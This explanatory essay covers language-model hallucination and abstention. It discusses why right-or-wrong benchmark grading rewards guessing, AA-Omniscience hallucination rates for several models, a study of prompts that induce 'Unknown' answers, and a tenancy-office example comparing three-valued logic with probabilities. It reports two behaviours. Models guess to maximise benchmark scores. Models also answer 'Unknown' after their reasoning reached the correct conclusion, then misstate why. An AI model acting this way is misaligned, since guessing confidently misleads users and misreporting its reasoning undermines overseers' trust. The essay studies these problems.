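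Under such grading, a model that admits ignorance scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but judging by its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. The researchers argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

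They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. Solving the earlier formula for the penalty gives this expression, and targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The paper misprints the 3 as 2. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

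An explicit target lets one model do well at every penalty by changing how often it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely answers may score best under one penalty and a model that often answers may score best under another. Testers can also vary the target and check whether the model's accuracy and error rate change as they should. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, which doesn't require the model to state any probabilities.

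Their argument shows which behaviour earns the most points, but not how much of models' guessing the grading causes. They trace other errors to pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the resulting model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But they argue that later versions need not hallucinate, because a system could answer from a database of known facts and otherwise say "I don't know". They also call the choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because it ignores how serious an error is and how uncertain the model was.

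*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the point that never abstaining is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading. It adds that training can worsen the problem if the reward favours long, confident answers over accurate ones.

### How often leading models guess

Researchers at Artificial Analysis responded to Kalai and colleagues with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Its first version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics. The models couldn't search for answers and were instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. A grading model marked each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to k = 1.

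The benchmark also measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers don't count in the denominator. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and leaves 30 unanswered, its rate is 10 / 40 = 25%, although it got only 10% of the questions wrong.

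The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis, and leaves out questions that had become too easy or were already public. The company published these rates in October and November:

| Model | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
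| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum effort.

Which model is best depends on how serious a mistake is. The next table shows scores recalculated for three values of k from Artificial Analysis' figures, including those for Claude Fable 5.1 in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The published numbers are rounded, so the last column could be off by a few points.

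| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 65 | 48 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 | 58 | 54 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 48 | 46 | 42 |

Fable 5.1 ranks first if there is no penalty for mistakes and last if each mistake loses 3 points. Its figures give a hallucination rate of about 69%, higher than any in the previous table. But nobody told these models about the 3-point penalty, and they might have abstained more if they had been given an explicit target of 0.75.

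A low hallucination rate doesn't mean a model knows much. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

A high rate doesn't prove that a model made bad decisions either. Suppose a model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers, gives them all, and gets 60 right. It also answered the 40 questions it couldn't get right, so its rate is 100%. With k = 1, answering was still the right decision, because the model scores 20 points and would have scored 0 by abstaining.

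Better models don't always guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon but had a higher hallucination rate, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra. But a new release can reduce guessing a great deal. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

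Tests of general ability are also starting to penalize guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its main Intelligence Index on the share of AA-Omniscience questions answered correctly and another 5% on avoiding guesses. Kalai and colleagues wanted this kind of change in mainstream tests, although the weight on guessing is still small.

### When the prompt causes the abstention

Models may also abstain because of how a question is presented. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on logic puzzles in which each conclusion was either true or false. Each model attempted 500 artificial puzzles from the FLD dataset and 500 in more natural language from FOLIO, with and without "Unknown" as an extra option.

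| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding "Unknown" to "True" and "False" | Models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points |
| Also labelling the three options A, B and C | Models chose "Unknown" about 34% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 points |
| Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" | No significant difference from "Unknown" |
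| Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" | Abstention changed by at most 6.2 points |
| Listing "Unknown" first or second instead of third | Abstention changed by at most 4.1 points |

The rates behind the average vary widely. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" for 69.4% of the FLD puzzles, while Gemini chose it for 15.4% of the FOLIO puzzles. On four tests with four answer options each, adding "Unknown" as a fifth option had little effect, and models chose it between 0.2% and 7.4% of the time.

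The random words worked because the models treated them as stand-ins for "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". So the abstentions depended much more on having a third option than on what it was called.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the puzzles on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, against 50% for random guessing. The researchers conclude that the models could answer but chose not to. That conclusion is too strong for many of the puzzles, since a model that could solve about a third of them and guessed the rest would also get about 66%. By the formula for k, a model with 66% confidence should answer if the penalty for a mistake is 1 point and abstain if it is 3. The prompts didn't set a penalty, so we can't tell from the experiment which abstentions were unreasonable.

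The models were also more likely to abstain on puzzles that needed more steps, which suggests some real uncertainty. But they chose "Unknown" for more than 20% of some puzzles with only one to three steps. Repeating the questions produced much the same abstentions, so random variation doesn't explain them. In the Gemma 4 family, training to follow instructions made the smaller models abstain more, but this effect mostly disappeared in the larger ones. The three main models are all small or fast versions, so the largest current models may behave differently.

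### "Undetermined" and "I can't tell"

"Unknown" can be the correct answer to a logic puzzle. Suppose all the office's file records about Vera's home is that everyone in her building is a tenant or an owner. "Vera is a tenant" is then undetermined, because it is true in one completion of the file and false in another. The assistant can be certain that "unknown" is correct. If the answer instead follows from the file, but only through a chain of 20 rules that the assistant fails to work out, the assistant should say "I can't tell".

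| Situation | Correct logical answer | What the assistant should say | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file leaves the matter open, and the assistant sees this | undetermined | "undetermined" | another fact |
| The file settles the matter, but the assistant can't work it out | true or false | "I can't tell" | more reasoning or a human check |

"Undetermined" is close to a truth value, because it depends on the statement and the facts in the file, not on the stakes. The assistant can assign it a probability, as it can for "true" and "false". Suppose it assigns 0.35 to "true", 0.05 to "false" and 0.6 to "undetermined". It should answer "undetermined" if a mistake loses 1 point, but abstain if a mistake loses 3. A form with only three options can't distinguish an answer of "undetermined" from an abstention.

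Ling and colleagues' models seem to have confused the two. When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models answered in 94.6% to 100% of cases that the puzzle itself had no answer, rather than that they couldn't solve it. Every one of these puzzles had an answer, so "Unknown" was a logical mistake in those cases, not a cautious abstention. The models did choose "Unknown" much more often for a separate set of puzzles that really were undetermined, so they weren't choosing it indiscriminately.

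The researchers suggest that training causes the confusion, because an example in which a model correctly abstains on an unanswerable question looks the same as one in which it abstains because the problem is too hard for it. They also used a second program to read the models' written reasoning. In 40.6% of the abstentions, the model had reached the correct conclusion in its reasoning but still answered "Unknown".

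Separate labels would fix part of the problem. An assistant could answer "true", "false", "not settled by the file" or "unable to decide", and staff would know whether to ring the applicant or read the file again.

### What an early cut-off loses

If an assistant turns probabilities into "true" or "unknown" before it applies a rule, the rule can no longer use the original numbers. Suppose three conditions must hold, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.75, they become true, true and unknown, which Kleene's "and" combines into unknown. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432.

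The table compares this file with two others.

| Probabilities of the three conditions | After the cut-off | Kleene's "and" | Probability of all three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | true, true, unknown | unknown | 0.43 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.74 | true, true, unknown | unknown | 0.73 |
| 0.76, 0.76, 0.76 | true, true, true | true | 0.44 |

The first two files look the same after the cut-off, although the second is much stronger. The assistant approves the third, even though at least one of its conditions probably fails. This error comes from entering "true" for three claims that are each only 76% likely, not from Kleene's tables.

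If the first applicant confirms by phone the condition that had a probability of 0.6, all three conditions count as true and the assistant approves the file. But the probability that all three hold is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is still below the office's cut-off for a single fact.

Applying the cut-off before combining conditions with "or" can make the assistant too cautious. Suppose either of two independent conditions is enough, and each has a probability of 0.6. The chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is above the cut-off. But each condition alone falls below it and is marked unknown, and under Kleene's tables two unknowns joined by "or" give another unknown.

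The office can avoid these errors by keeping the probabilities until the end and applying one cut-off to the final decision, where it knows how serious a mistake would be. But if the office doesn't assume independence, the probability for the first file could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

### The case for a coarse value

A plain "unknown" still has practical advantages, especially when a fact is missing. If Vera left a box blank and the office has no other evidence about her household, "unknown" leaves out nothing the office knows. A probability of 0.6 would need another source, perhaps data on other applicants, and Vera could reasonably object to a refusal based on how strangers live.

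It is also easier to audit. A manager can check that the household box was blank, that the rule needed it, and that the assistant therefore asked. To check a probability of 0.432, the manager would need to know where the three numbers behind it came from, whether they were calibrated, and whether the conditions were independent. A model's stated confidence may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions, and even a precise calculation would carry that error into the result.

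Finally, "unknown" can trigger an action without any arithmetic. Erwin and colleagues' "Maybe" system uses it to choose the next question. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit systems that send hard questions to other tools, even if they contain less knowledge. An "unknown" could also send Vera's form to a person.

Human checks also take time. With the cut-off of 0.75 in the tenancy example, staff would have to read 30 of every 100 letters, and applicants would wait for their decisions. If staff can check only ten, the office has to lower the cut-off to 0.5 and accept 16 mistakes instead of 8. Storing the probability with each label would let the office change the cut-off later without running the assistant again.
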